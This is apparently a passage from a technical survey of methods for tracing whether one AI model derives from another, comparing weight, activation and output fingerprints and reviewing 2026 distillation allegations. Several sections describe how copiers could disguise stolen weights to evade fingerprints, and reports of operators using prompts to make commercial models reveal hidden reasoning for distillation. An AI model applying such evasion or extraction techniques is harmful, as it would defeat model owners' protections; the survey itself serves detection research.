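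Reordering leaves the spectral trace unchanged, but rescaling can distort it because doubling some weights and halving others changes their sum of squares. Chen and colleagues did not include rescaling in their robustness tests.

*modelDNA* is a working tool that estimates the probability that one model derives from another. It uses a simple statistical model to combine four signals: the cosine similarity of sampled weights, the spread of weights in each layer, some smaller vectors such as biases, and the largest singular values. Because the tool samples the same positions in every model, it can download 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7-billion-parameter model instead of about 15 gigabytes.

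The table shows how the three methods performed. The rows are not directly comparable across methods, because *modelDNA* reports probabilities and the others report similarities.

| | Centred residual signature | Spectral trace | *modelDNA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related and unrelated pairs | 21 and 24 small models; 3 and 7 public models | 20 and 37 | 13 and 107 |
| Lowest score after fine-tuning | 0.980 | 0.997 | 0.943 |
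| Continued training | 0.336 (CodeLlama) | Not tested | 0.980 or higher |
| Merging | Followed the inherited share | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Lowest score after pruning | 0.855 (70% of weights removed) | 1.000 (30% removed) | Not tested |
| Highest unrelated score | 0.004 | 0.930 | 0.660 |

Each method separated all its related pairs from all its unrelated ones. The hardest case was CodeLlama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 much further on code. That extra training lowered its centred residual score to 0.336, compared with 0.995 for Llama-2-7B-chat, but this was still far above the highest score among seven independent models of the same design, 0.0004. (The paper's text gives a lower maximum of 0.00005.)

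The merging tests differ in difficulty. Chen and colleagues' score of 1.000 is unsurprising because they merged two derivatives of the same base, so all the weights came from one family. *Training Leaves Traces* mixed a small network with an unrelated one in different proportions, or transplanted some of its blocks. The score rose almost in proportion to the inherited share, and AUROC was 1.00 for mixtures and 0.98 for transplants. Plain cosine similarity did just as well on the mixtures and slightly better on the transplants, since nobody had reordered the weights.

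*Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) compares the singular values of gate weights, which control how much of a feed-forward layer's signal passes through. This method and an adapted version of HuRef both reached the maximum AUROC of 1.0 on the same 29 pairs. The paper leaves merging, adversarial fine-tuning and searches of large collections for further study.

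A detector can score perfectly on samples this small and still make a fair number of errors in practice. One that missed a fifth of all derived models would find 13 out of 13 about 5% of the time.

### What a copy's weights reveal beyond ancestry

Some comparisons can also indicate how far a derived model has moved from its base. Chen and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning rotates the main directions in each weight matrix. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,200 examples, the lowest-scoring directions had an average alignment of 0.976 with the base, which fell to 0.889 with 52,000 examples. The spectral trace was at least 0.998 in both cases.

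However, a low alignment can have different causes. Rounding Qwen2.5-7B's weights to four bits lowered it to 0.357, and three kinds of further training on Qwen3-14B lowered it to between 0.356 and 0.360. An investigator could conclude that something had altered the weights substantially, but would need other evidence to tell quantisation from training.

Similarity between models that share a developer but not a base is harder to measure. Chen and colleagues tested whether the spectral trace could distinguish such pairs, for example two sizes of Qwen2.5, from models by unrelated developers. Its AUROC was 0.850, compared with 0.655 for the best earlier method that could compare models of different depths. But adding a little noise to the weights reduced the score for two sizes of Gemma from 0.617 to 0.029, and the score for Mistral-7B and its larger relative Mixtral from 0.868 to 0.426. The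 researchers describe the scores as robust to noise, but this holds only for base models and their derivatives, not for these pairs. Evidence of a shared developer therefore seems much weaker than evidence of inherited weights.

### Resistance to disguise

*Training Leaves Traces* tested several fingerprints on small networks after reordering and rescaling their weights. The centred residual signature kept an AUROC of 1.0 throughout, even after some fine-tuning. Plain cosine similarity fell to 0.80 when reordering and rescaling were combined, and two other weight comparisons fell to 0. A method that first searched for the best alignment of the hidden units also scored 1.0, but on a small GPT-2 model it took 388 milliseconds per pair, compared with 5 for the signature.

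Someone who knows the formula can attack it more directly. The researchers adjusted a small network's weights to lower its score while keeping its outputs as close as possible to the original's. Bringing the score down to the level of an unrelated model raised the network's error by 1.5%, and pushing it clearly below that level raised the error by 12%. A thief might accept the 1.5% increase. The experiment used one kind of small network, so the increase for a language model could be larger or smaller.

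*modelDNA* is more vulnerable to rearrangement, because three of its four signals depend on the order or scale of the weights. *modelDNA* expects the singular values to survive, and the tool reports a mismatch between the signals as suspicious in itself. Another approach looks for effects of the starting weights in how a model behaves. According to *modelDNA*, a method called SeedPrints showed that biases from the random seed persist through training.

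### Where a trained encoder could add something

A momentum-trained encoder has almost no room to improve on these formulas at the usual task of recognising an undisguised copy with the same architecture. Training it with reordered copies as positives would also be inefficient, because it would need many examples to become approximately invariant to reordering, whereas a product of two matrices is already exactly invariant.

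Features that reordering does not change, such as block signatures or singular values, would make better inputs for the encoder. Work on program code supports this, since the choice of representation mattered more there than the choice of contrastive method. Reordered copies would then produce identical inputs and could no longer serve as positives, so training would need positives made by real changes such as fine-tuning or pruning.

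The clearest weakness of these methods is in matching models whose architecture has changed. The centred residual signature requires both models to have the same number of blocks and the same internal width. *modelDNA* found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers. The spectral trace can compare models of different depths, but its fragile results for models of different sizes suggest that stretching a profile loses much of the evidence.

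Detecting a derived model whose depth has changed may not require a trained encoder. An investigator could compare every block of one model with every block of the other and look for strong matches, including several matches to the same original block. The centred residual method already calculates all these similarities before it pairs the blocks, so allowing unequal numbers of blocks would be a modest extension. *modelDNA* likewise describes a search over depths as something not yet built.

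Changes in width are harder to handle. If someone deletes a tenth of the internal dimensions from every layer, the block signatures no longer have the same length as the original's, and the investigator may not know which dimensions are missing. SANE's fixed-length tokens let it process networks of different shapes, so an encoder that used them could learn from copies cut down in different ways. However, each of SANE's training populations used a single architecture. The researchers used an encoder trained on ResNet-18s to embed image classifiers of other sizes and designs, but they compared those embeddings with the classifiers' accuracy, not their ancestry. The experiments therefore don't show whether SANE's embeddings would match a narrowed copy to its source.

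An encoder that gives each model a single embedding is less promising for detecting partial reuse. If 4 of a model's 32 blocks come from the protected model unchanged, the centred residual score should be about 4/32, or 0.125, far above the scores of the unrelated language models. But averaging all 32 blocks into one learned embedding could obscure the four that were copied.

For merged models, *modelDNA* can even recover the recipe. Most merging methods add up the parents' weights in roughly fixed proportions. If y is the merged model's sample of weights and xᵢ is the sample from candidate parent i, the tool finds proportions αᵢ such that

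y ≈ Σ αᵢ xᵢ, with Σ αᵢ = 1

The creators of Monarch-7B published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 for its three parents, and the tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It still did not certify the model as a merge, because random deletions during merging had added noise and two of the parents were very similar. The results also depend on the list of candidates. In another test, the list contained a model's grandparents but not its true parent, and the tool assigned 44% of the weight to one grandparent.

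An encoder might help find candidates for that list, especially if it embedded each layer separately. A pool of 600 models with 32 layers each would provide 19,200 training items, enough to make a queue of several thousand keys reasonable. The queue would still contain false negatives, because some of its layers would come from related models. Searching layer by layer could identify which parts of a suspect model came from which source, which a single similarity score cannot do.

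Fixed formulas can produce compact fingerprints, so fast search doesn't necessarily require learned embeddings. The spectral trace of a 32-layer model, for example, is only 224 numbers. A *modelDNA* fingerprint is much larger, at about 1.5 megabytes, so fingerprints for the 2.9 million repositories on the hosting site Hugging Face in July 2026 would fill about 4.4 terabytes. Searching that much data repeatedly would be demanding but feasible.

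Multiplying the centred residual signature by a fixed random matrix should also shrink it without any training. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, this could reduce the block signatures from about 537 million numbers in total to 1,000 while roughly preserving the similarity between models. The typical error would be about 0.03, small enough to detect even CodeLlama's similarity of 0.336. This would work only for models with the same dimensions and blocks in the same order.

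Reading the weights is the slower step. *modelDNA* needs about two minutes to sample a 7-billion-parameter model, and at that rate 2.9 million repositories would take 11 years over a single connection. Many of those models are smaller and the work is easy to divide among machines, so the actual time would be shorter. A trained encoder would not avoid this step, because it would have to download the same weights.

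## Matching models by their responses to fixed inputs

An investigator who cannot download a suspect model can still send it inputs and study its responses. Investigators usually send the same inputs to the suspect model and the model it may derive from, turn each model's responses into a vector and compare the vectors. The responses can be visible outputs or, if the investigator has the weights, internal activations. Models of any shape can process the same inputs, so this approach also works where formulas for comparing weights fail, such as when someone has narrowed a network's layers.

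Unrelated models often respond alike, so the methods differ mainly in which inputs they use and how they discount this agreement.

### Comparing activations

Comparing two models' activations entry by entry doesn't work, because the units may be in a different order and one model may have more of them. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead measures whether two models agree about which inputs are similar. It first subtracts each unit's average over all the inputs. For each model, it then fills a table with the dot products of the activations for every pair of inputs. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables, K and L:

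CKA(K, L) = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (√Σ Kᵢⱼ² × √Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

This invented example shows the activations for three inputs after subtracting the averages.

| Input | Model A | Model A with its units swapped | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 2) | (2, 0) | −1 |
| 3 | (−2, −2) | (−2, −2) | 0 |

Swapping A's units changes none of the dot products, so CKA between the two versions of A is exactly 1. Model B has only one unit, but CKA can still be computed between A and B, and it is 8 / (12.65 × 2), or about 0.32.

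REEF, a training-free fingerprint for language models, uses CKA to compare the activations of a protected model and a suspect model. *SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) lists its AUROC on LeafBench as 0.896. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models, REEF detected 63% of related ones. *SELF*, which compares weights, did better on that benchmark, although the two tests may have used different pairs of models. REEF also needs the weight file, so it is most useful when a change of architecture prevents a direct comparison of weights.

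Radwan (2026), in *The Shared Substrate of Modern Encoders*, applied CKA to image encoders and corrected a known bias. Plain CKA tends to give wide networks high scores whether or not they are related. Radwan shuffled one model's responses 200 times so that they no longer matched the other model's inputs, and found the score τ that only 5% of the shuffles exceeded. If s is the original score, the corrected score is

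(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

with negative results set to 0. For example, a score of 0.70 with τ at 0.40 becomes 0.50. With 100 test images, the correction raised the AUROC for recognising encoders of the same broad family from 0.863 to 0.906. With the full set of images it made no difference.

The AUROC for recognising a broad family reached 0.92, but the method was much worse at finding a parent. Among eight real derived models, it picked the right parent for only four, and the AUROC for descent was 0.678. Copies with weights rounded to 8 bits were easy to trace, but derivatives of EfficientNet-B0 looked more like MobileNetV3, a different network of similar design, than like their parent. In a separate test, Radwan imitated quantisation, pruning and fine-tuning by altering the recorded activations instead of the weights. The method found the right model under every realistic alteration, so the imitations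 were evidently too easy a test.

In the same study, seven ResNet-50 classifiers trained independently with different recipes had a median corrected score of 0.776 with one another, compared with 0.635 for pairs of different architectures. By this measure, the seven unrelated models look related, which could lead to false accusations, although Radwan presents the result as success at spotting near-duplicates. CKA is also symmetric, so even a correct match doesn't show which model came first.

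### Perturbation fingerprints and a contrastive encoder

*Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks Globally via Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes the published system most like the proposed detector. The system trains a contrastive encoder on models' responses, but without a queue or a momentum encoder. It is meant to detect pirated image classifiers, which are trained on a protected model's answers, and to distinguish them from independent classifiers trained on overlapping data.

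The fingerprints rely on adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern, v, that has this effect on most images. Adding v changes the predicted class with probability at least 1 − δ, while the length of v stays below a limit ξ. Whether a pattern works depends on where the classifier's boundaries between classes lie. A pirated copy tends to have similar boundaries to the original, so a pattern that works on one should work on the other. It should work less well on an independent classifier.

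1. The owner computes v from the protected model, using its weights.
2. The program sorts the protected model's training images into 100 clusters by their last-layer representations and picks one image from each.
3. It sends each image to a model twice, with and without v, and records the probability of every class. With ten classes, this gives a fingerprint of 2,000 numbers.
4. It makes 200 views of each model's fingerprint by replacing the images with close neighbours from the same clusters.
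5. An encoder learns from these views. The protected model and five pirated copies share one label, and five independent models share another. The loss resembles InfoNCE but averages over many positives, since any two views with the same label count as a match.
6. To judge a suspect model, the program averages the cosine similarity between its embeddings and the protected model's.

The researchers trained 81 networks for each of two datasets and 241 for the third, and tested the encoder on the networks it hadn't seen. The table gives the range of average similarities across architectures and training methods. IPGuard is an older method that uses images near a classifier's decision boundaries.

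| Dataset | Similarity of pirated copies | Similarity of independent models | AUROC | AUROC of IPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 0.88–1.00 | 0.00–0.11 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.05–0.30 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.73–0.82 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.98 | 0.61 |

The method still separated pirated copies from independent models when a model returned only its top class. On FashionMNIST, pirated copies kept a similarity above 0.88 after fine-tuning, quantisation or pruning. Adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist perturbations, eventually erased the difference between pirated and independent models, but it lowered the copy's performance by 17 percentage points.

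It is unclear how much the contrastive loss contributed. Peng and colleagues call it vital, but their evidence is a pair of two-dimensional plots comparing their encoder with an autoencoder, a network trained only to reconstruct its input. The contrastive encoder mixed the pirated copies with the protected model and kept the independent models apart, while the autoencoder put all three groups in separate clusters. The comparison includes no AUROC for the autoencoder or for a plain distance between fingerprints. The raw fingerprints of the three groups already formed separate clusters before any encoding, so the choice of inputs may account for most of the method's performance.

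Another experiment bears on whether such an encoder could serve many owners. The researchers used an encoder trained for one FashionMNIST classifier to protect a second, independent one, with a new perturbation computed from the second model. Pirated copies of the second model had an average similarity of 0.85 to it, and independent models 0.33. The experiment doesn't show whether the encoder learned something general about copying or only learned to detect whether the perturbation works. If it only detects whether the perturbation works, counting how many predictions change would do nearly as well.

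The encoder also needs examples of pirated and independent models. An owner can make both, so the method doesn't require known real-world parent–child pairs, though it does require the owner to make derivatives.

Mu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Model Provenance via Model DNA*, have a similar requirement. For each example xᵢ in the source model's training data, their system adds the output of a model M to the output of a second network g, called the generator:

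oᵢ = g(xᵢ) + M(xᵢ)

Together, these vectors form the model's "DNA". A contrastive loss moves the source's vectors towards those of a fine-tuned derivative and away from those of an independent model. A classifier then uses a pair of vectors to predict whether the models are related. In the image experiments, training used five derivatives and five independent models.

With a single example, the system was right 90% to 96% of the time for image classifiers and 84% to 94% for text classifiers. Averaging over all the examples gave the correct answer in every image test. Removing the generator lowered accuracy by about 8 to 18 percentage points. Mu and colleagues did not test the system without its contrastive loss or compare it with a plain distance between outputs. They also restricted the task to fine-tuned models with the source's architecture, for which comparing weights is usually easy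 if the investigator has them.

### Encoders that read many outputs at once

Both of these encoders learn from models whose relationship is known. *Learning Robust Representations Of Generative Models Using Set-Based Artificial Fingerprints* (Song and AbdAlmageed, 2022) requires only a record of which model produced each output. Its positive pairs are two batches of images from the same generator, and its negative pairs are batches from different generators. This is the image equivalent of pairing two sets of answers from one language model, so the method works "without labelled pairs" in the strictest sense.

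The encoder processes each image separately, averages the results and passes the average through another small network. Because of the averaging, the order of the images has no effect, and traces that recur across a batch can outweigh the content of any one picture. The researchers trained 23 generators on the same photographs of faces so that differences between their images would reflect the generators and not the training data.

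A classifier trained on the embeddings to name the generator behind a batch of images was right 93.1% of the time on an older collection of four generators and 73.8% of the time on the paper's more varied collection. An encoder that read one image at a time scored 90.3% and 72.2%, so reading batches helped only slightly. The fingerprints became more distinctive as batches grew to about 100 images, and the results became more consistent up to 300.

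The embeddings also grouped generators by design. StyleGAN was next to its successor StyleGAN2, and most variational autoencoders, another type of generator, formed their own cluster. Song and AbdAlmageed regard these clusters as hidden families of models, but the researchers had trained the generators separately, so none was derived from another. An encoder that has only learned to recognise individual models can therefore place unrelated models of similar design close together.

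*FDLLM* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence against contrastive training. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model to tell which of 20 known models wrote a text, using an ordinary classification loss that rewards a high probability for the correct name. The fine-tuned model scored 96.6% on macro F1, a measure of accuracy that weights all 20 models equally. They also considered a contrastive loss but found the classification loss "more effective and practical".

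They give no figures for that comparison. Their contrastive loss adds up squared distances, so unlike InfoNCE, it has no low temperature to make it concentrate on the hardest negatives. Their task also favours classification, because the list of possible authors is fixed. Adding a model to the list requires further training, which took under 20 minutes with 50 samples per new model. An encoder could embed a new model immediately, which an owner searching for unknown copies would need.

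*FDLLM* gives better evidence about changes of subject. Its score fell to 49.9% on answers to everyday questions, which differed from the training texts. When Fu and colleagues instead trained on the answers and tested on the original texts, the score was 19.4%. These drops are a reason to send every model the same inputs instead of comparing whatever text is available.

### Training-free comparisons of text

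Several recent methods compare language models' outputs without training an encoder. PhyloLM builds family trees of models from the similarity of their sampled outputs. For a given prompt, its measure of overlap is

Σₜ √(Pₐ(t) × P_b(t))

where Pₐ(t) and P_b(t) are the probabilities that models a and b assign to token t. The overlap is 1 if the two models assign identical probabilities and 0 if they have no possible token in common.

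*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) ignores the probabilities and compares only which tokens rank highest. It gives each model 250 unfinished statements, such as "The capital of Bhutan is", and lists the model's 20 most likely next tokens for each. The similarity between two models is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one, averaged over the prompts. Two lists of 20 that share 10 tokens score 10/30, or 0.33. On a pool of 26 models, this measure distinguished pairs within the same lineage group from other pairs with an AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.765 for a measure based on PhyloLM's.

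*TokenPrint* also shows how similar two models are depending on how they are related. The table uses predictions read from near the end of each network, which requires access to the weights. The last column subtracts a pair's overlap on mismatched prompts, which comes largely from shared vocabulary.

| Relationship | Pairs | Average overlap | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained separately on identical data | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
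| Base model and derivative | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Same lineage group, different sizes | 36 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 30 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| No documented relationship | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Models that shared training data but no weights scored higher than models that had inherited weights. But the three derivatives in the second row are unusually hard cases, because DeepSeek made them by training Qwen and Llama models extensively on the outputs of its R1 model. Their scores range from 0.29 to 0.57, whereas two Qwen2.5 models scored 0.76 and 0.81 against their own instruction-tuned versions. Scores therefore stay high after ordinary fine-tuning, but a heavily retrained derivative can score lower against its base than independent models trained on the same text score against each other.

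Wu and colleagues ranked 33 candidate bases for each of five DeepSeek R1 derivatives. The true base came first once and second four times. In two of those four cases, an instruction-tuned version of the true base ranked first. The method thus identifies the right group of related models more reliably than the exact base, much like CKA on image encoders. It can also work with limited access, since the five most likely output tokens were enough for an AUROC of 0.87 in the full pool of 32 models.

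*Stemma* needs only text from the suspect model. It uses multiple-choice questions, so differences in wording don't affect the comparison. From 3,000 questions in MMLU, a public exam-style benchmark, Zhang and colleagues select 40 to which the source model gives firm but unusual wrong answers. They check that the source model's answer stays the same whatever the order of the options, and use one unrelated background model to judge whether the answer is unusual. The suspect model then answers each question four times, with the options in different positions. The suspect model's score is the share of its 160 answers that match the source model's.

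The main test used seven groups of models, each with a pretrained model, an instruction-tuned version and six variants made by fine-tuning, merging, quantisation and distillation. The overall AUROC combines all of these, so it could be high even if results are weaker for one kind of change. A second test ran seven instruction-tuned models with different system prompts, role-play, step-by-step reasoning, retrieved documents and sampling settings. The table compares *Stemma* with the first-token agreement test of Nikolić and colleagues. Detection rates are for a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unrelated pairs as related.

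| Test | *Stemma*: AUROC | *Stemma*: detection | First-token agreement: AUROC | First-token agreement: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 0.967 | 88% | 0.556 | 19% |
| Changed prompts and settings | 0.995 | 94% | 0.570 | 23% |
| Main test, no chat formatting | 0.965 | 90% | 0.988 | at most 82% |

In the test with changed prompts, the related pairs were only different set-ups of the same model or a pretrained model and its instruction-tuned version. They included no merged or distilled models, so the higher score in that test doesn't mean that changing the prompts helps.

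The last row shows that most of *Stemma*'s lead comes from its tolerance of chat formatting. Chat services add this formatting to each message, and first-token agreement fell almost to chance when only one of the two models received it. When both received plain text, first-token agreement ranked pairs slightly better than *Stemma*, though *Stemma* still detected more of them at the strict threshold. An outsider usually can't remove a service's formatting, so tolerating it is an advantage. However, *Stemma*'s questions come from a public benchmark, and a suspect model's developer could train the model to answer them differently.

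*SetPrint*, from November 2026, measures how a model's answers change when someone slightly damages the question. Han and colleagues take four programming prompts and make four altered versions of each by swapping neighbouring letters in five words. They collect ten answers to each version, 200 in all, and use a ready-made text encoder to turn the answers into vectors. Subtracting the average answer to the original prompt from the average answer to an altered version, and scaling the result to length 1, gives a response change r. For the K = 16 changes of source model S and suspect model T, the score is

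score(S, T) = (1/K) Σ (rᵢˢ − r̄ˢ) · (rᵢᵀ − r̄ᵀ)

Here r̄ is the average of a model's 16 changes. Subtracting it removes changes common to all the model's answers, such as a tendency to become longer when the prompt contains errors. Without this step, AUROC fell from 0.776 to 0.755, and the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate fell from 40% to 33%.

The next table shows the results on LeafBench, where the suspect models included fine-tuned and quantised copies and models with changed sampling settings. LLM DNA represents a model by its responses to a shared set of questions. Han and colleagues added a classifier trained on labelled examples. ZeroPrint is the method from *Reading Between the Lines*.

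| Method | Evidence | Uses training | AUROC | Detection at 1% false accusations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REEF | Activations | No | 0.896 | 63% |
| LLM DNA with classifier | Text | Yes | 0.806 | 29% |
| *SetPrint* | Text | No | 0.776 | 40% |
| ZeroPrint | Text | No | 0.720 | 37% |
| LLMmap | Text | Yes | 0.632 | 25% |

Training improved the overall ranking for LLM DNA but didn't help when false accusations must be rare, since *SetPrint* detected more related models at the strict threshold. Han and colleagues did not test *Stemma*, but its own benchmark was not obviously easier than LeafBench, since LLMmap and ZeroPrint scored 0.665 and 0.617 on it. *Stemma* is therefore probably the strongest of these methods when only text is available, but a direct comparison with *SetPrint* would be better evidence.

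### Which responses could train a momentum encoder

A general encoder needs the same kind of record from every model in its training pool. That excludes the finished fingerprints of Peng and colleagues and of *Stemma*, because each uses inputs chosen to suit one protected model. *Stemma*'s full list of 3,000 questions would still work. A model's record could be the share of times it picked each option across the four orderings, giving 12,000 numbers. Collecting these records from 600 models would take 7.2 million short answers, which is far less work than fine-tuning hundreds of copies.

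When a model's weights are available, CKA's tables are a good alternative. With 200 inputs, a table has 20,100 distinct entries whatever the model's size. CKA is already a cosine similarity between these tables, so the encoder would learn which entries to emphasise. Independently trained models of the same design, such as Radwan's seven ResNet-50s, would make ideal negatives because plain CKA confuses them. For *TokenPrint*'s lists, the best negatives would be models trained separately on the same text.

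*SetPrint*'s response changes would also be easy to collect, but they illustrate a problem with pairing unrelated sets of answers. When Han and colleagues compared each change with one from a randomly chosen prompt, AUROC fell to 0.494. Subtracting the averages more or less guarantees this, so the result doesn't prove that answers to different prompts have nothing in common. It does mean that the encoder needs information about which prompt produced each response. Repeating the same prompts under different settings, as LLMmap does, would be a safer way to make positive pairs.

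The main benefit of training against many negatives, rather than using a plain distance, would be learning which responses are distinctive. A plain distance gives equal weight to an answer that almost every model gives and one that only a single family gives. *Stemma* already corrects for this with one background model, and using three improved results only modestly. Hundreds of negatives might therefore add little beyond a few controls. A fair test would compare the encoder with a simple formula that gives common responses less weight, but nobody seems to have done this.

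The queue would usually be unnecessary. With 12,000 numbers per model, the records of 600 models would take up about 29 megabytes, so a small encoder could compare every model with all the others in a single batch. A momentum encoder might still help, as it did in MoCo v3.

A queue would be more useful if the encoder had to read raw outputs. A batch of 64 image sets with 300 images each contains 19,200 images, but a queue would store only one embedding per set. Large batches are also difficult for text when the encoder is a large language model. *FDLLM* trained with two texts per batch, which would leave a contrastive loss with almost no negatives. If Fu and colleagues tried their contrastive loss with batches this small, that could partly explain why it did worse, and a queue might have helped.

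## Recognising distilled copies

Distillation is the hardest kind of derivation to detect because the student may share neither weights nor architecture with its teacher. Any trace of the teacher must then be in the student's learned outputs. LiteGuard's mixed results for distilled copies of small networks suggest that this trace can be clear or almost absent, depending on the task.

The trace also depends on what the teacher's service returns. Probabilities give the student the teacher's ranking of the alternatives at every token. When the service returns only text, the student gets just the chosen token each time and needs far more examples to learn the same preferences.

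### What the 2026 allegations rest on

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of distilling its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the labs generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek.

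The evidence Anthropic described came from account activity. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic. Metadata from other requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign matched its public product roadmap, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic described no comparison between Claude and the three labs' models. The "behavioral fingerprinting systems" it mentioned look for signs of distillation in incoming requests, not for traces of Claude in another model.

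In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Anthropic made a larger allegation, attributing over 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to Alibaba. It said Alibaba used a fixed prompt to make Claude write out its reasoning before each answer, then turned the transcripts into training data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Although this is a claim about what particular models learned, Anthropic's account of the campaign again does not compare Qwen with Claude.

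OpenAI's evidence also concerned activity on its own service. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which OpenAI published on September 30, describes how operators manipulated its models into reproducing hidden reasoning. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI linked parts of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence for the link.

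Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to draw conclusions about a model from such activity. In July, OpenAI's Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled K3 from OpenAI's models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*). Outside researchers pointed to a lack of evidence for US claims about K3 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The campaign that OpenAI later disclosed doesn't settle the question. It could have supplied little of K3's training data, since OpenAI first saw it in the first week of July and people were already discussing K3 by July 22.

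DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not publicly responded to the accusations when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Alibaba, also accused, had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when Chen and Zhang (2026), *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, was published. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US government's allegations on September 9. It said they lacked factual and legal grounds and called distillation a widely used, neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

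Account records can show that a lab collected a teacher's answers, but not how much those answers shaped a particular model. They can also miss some of the answers a lab collects. Anthropic said that labs buy transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from resellers. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) calls this route elusive. Testing the student itself would help with both problems.

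### Telling a student from its teacher

*Every Model Leaves a Trace*, from October 2026, measures how different students' answers are from their teachers'. The researchers sent 799 open-ended prompts to each model and trained a simple classifier to decide which of two models wrote an answer. They kept all answers to each prompt together, so the classifier was never tested on a prompt it had trained on.

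The classifier used four kinds of feature:

- 25 measures of structure, such as the length of the answer, its headings, its punctuation and how often it repeats phrases
- 17 measures of vocabulary and grammar, together with common sequences of parts of speech
- short sequences of words and characters
- a 1,536-number embedding from a ready-made text encoder

The table shows the classifier's accuracy with all four combined; guessing would give 50%. To remove surface cues, the researchers cut the beginning and end of each answer and stripped out formatting, capitals and punctuation. For the paraphrased versions, another language model rewrote the whole answer.

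| Teacher and student | Original answers | Surface cues removed | Paraphrased | Paraphrased, then surface cues removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B and Minitron 4B | 74.6% | 71.3% | 67.4% | 65.6% |
| Mistral-NeMo 12B and Minitron 8B | 99.6% | 98.6% | 88.2% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-2 27B and Gemma-2 2B | 77.9% | 68.4% | 71.9% | 62.8% |

Students were at least as easy to tell from their teachers as many ordinary related models are from each other. For example, the same classifier was right only 61.4% of the time when distinguishing the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1.

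The Mistral result may have little to do with distillation. After the removal of surface cues, the structural features measured little more than length and repetition, yet they alone were 98.4% accurate. Paraphrasing the original answers lowered their accuracy to 73.1%. The student may have repeated itself more, and paraphrasing would remove that repetition. The paper's detailed results also label the teacher, but not the student, as instruction-tuned, so the classifier might have been detecting the lack of instruction tuning.

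Not all three students are clean examples of distillation, either. Nvidia makes its Minitron models by pruning a larger model and then retraining what remains on the larger model's outputs, so both Minitrons keep some of the larger model's weights. The results are therefore weaker evidence about students trained only on their teacher's text.

Low accuracy at telling two models apart shows only that the chosen features don't separate single answers well, not that one model was distilled from the other. A student may be hard to tell from its teacher, but two models might also write alike because they trained on similar data or because the same company tuned them. They may also be easy to separate with more text. If a classifier is right 75% of the time on each answer and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 25 answers will be right more than 99% of the time.

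High accuracy doesn't rule out ancestry either, as the Mistral pair shows. A useful test would check whether the suspect model is closer to its alleged teacher than to comparable models. If the classifier separated the suspect from the alleged teacher 75% of the time, but from each of 20 comparable models at least 90% of the time, that would be evidence of a specific connection. If it also scored about 75% on half of the 20, the result for the alleged teacher would be very weak evidence of one. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* doesn't include this test, because it compares each student only with its own teacher.

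Accuracy also depends on the prompts. In a separate test with eight models from different families, where guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, the classifier identified the model that wrote the text for 95% of answers that gave arguments or advice but only 36% of rewritten passages. Rewriting leaves little room for models to differ. This is a problem for the 2026 cases because the campaigns mostly targeted coding and tool use, where the task often dictates much of the answer.

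### Testing for the teacher's data

Another approach is to look for signs of the teacher's training data. *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models*, by Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues, presents such a test for image encoders trained without labels, including those trained by contrastive learning. Companies sell access to encoders online, and a thief can train a copy on the embeddings the service returns. An earlier attack copied an ImageNet encoder with fewer than a fifth of the queries needed to train the original.

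The thief can train the copy with the InfoNCE loss, treating the original's embedding and the copy's embedding of the same image as a positive pair. The copy learns to reproduce the original's embeddings, including slight differences between how the original represents its training images and new ones. These differences are too small to detect in one image, but they add up over many.

The test assumes that a neutral arbitrator has the owner's private training data and full access to the suspect encoder.

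1. The arbitrator splits the training images into two sets, A and B, and obtains new images, N, from the same source.
2. The suspect encoder embeds all three sets.
3. The arbitrator fits a Gaussian mixture model to the embeddings of B. This model describes where embeddings usually fall, as a sum of overlapping bell-shaped clouds.
4. The mixture model gives every embedding in A and N a log-likelihood, which is higher when the embedding falls where those of B are common.
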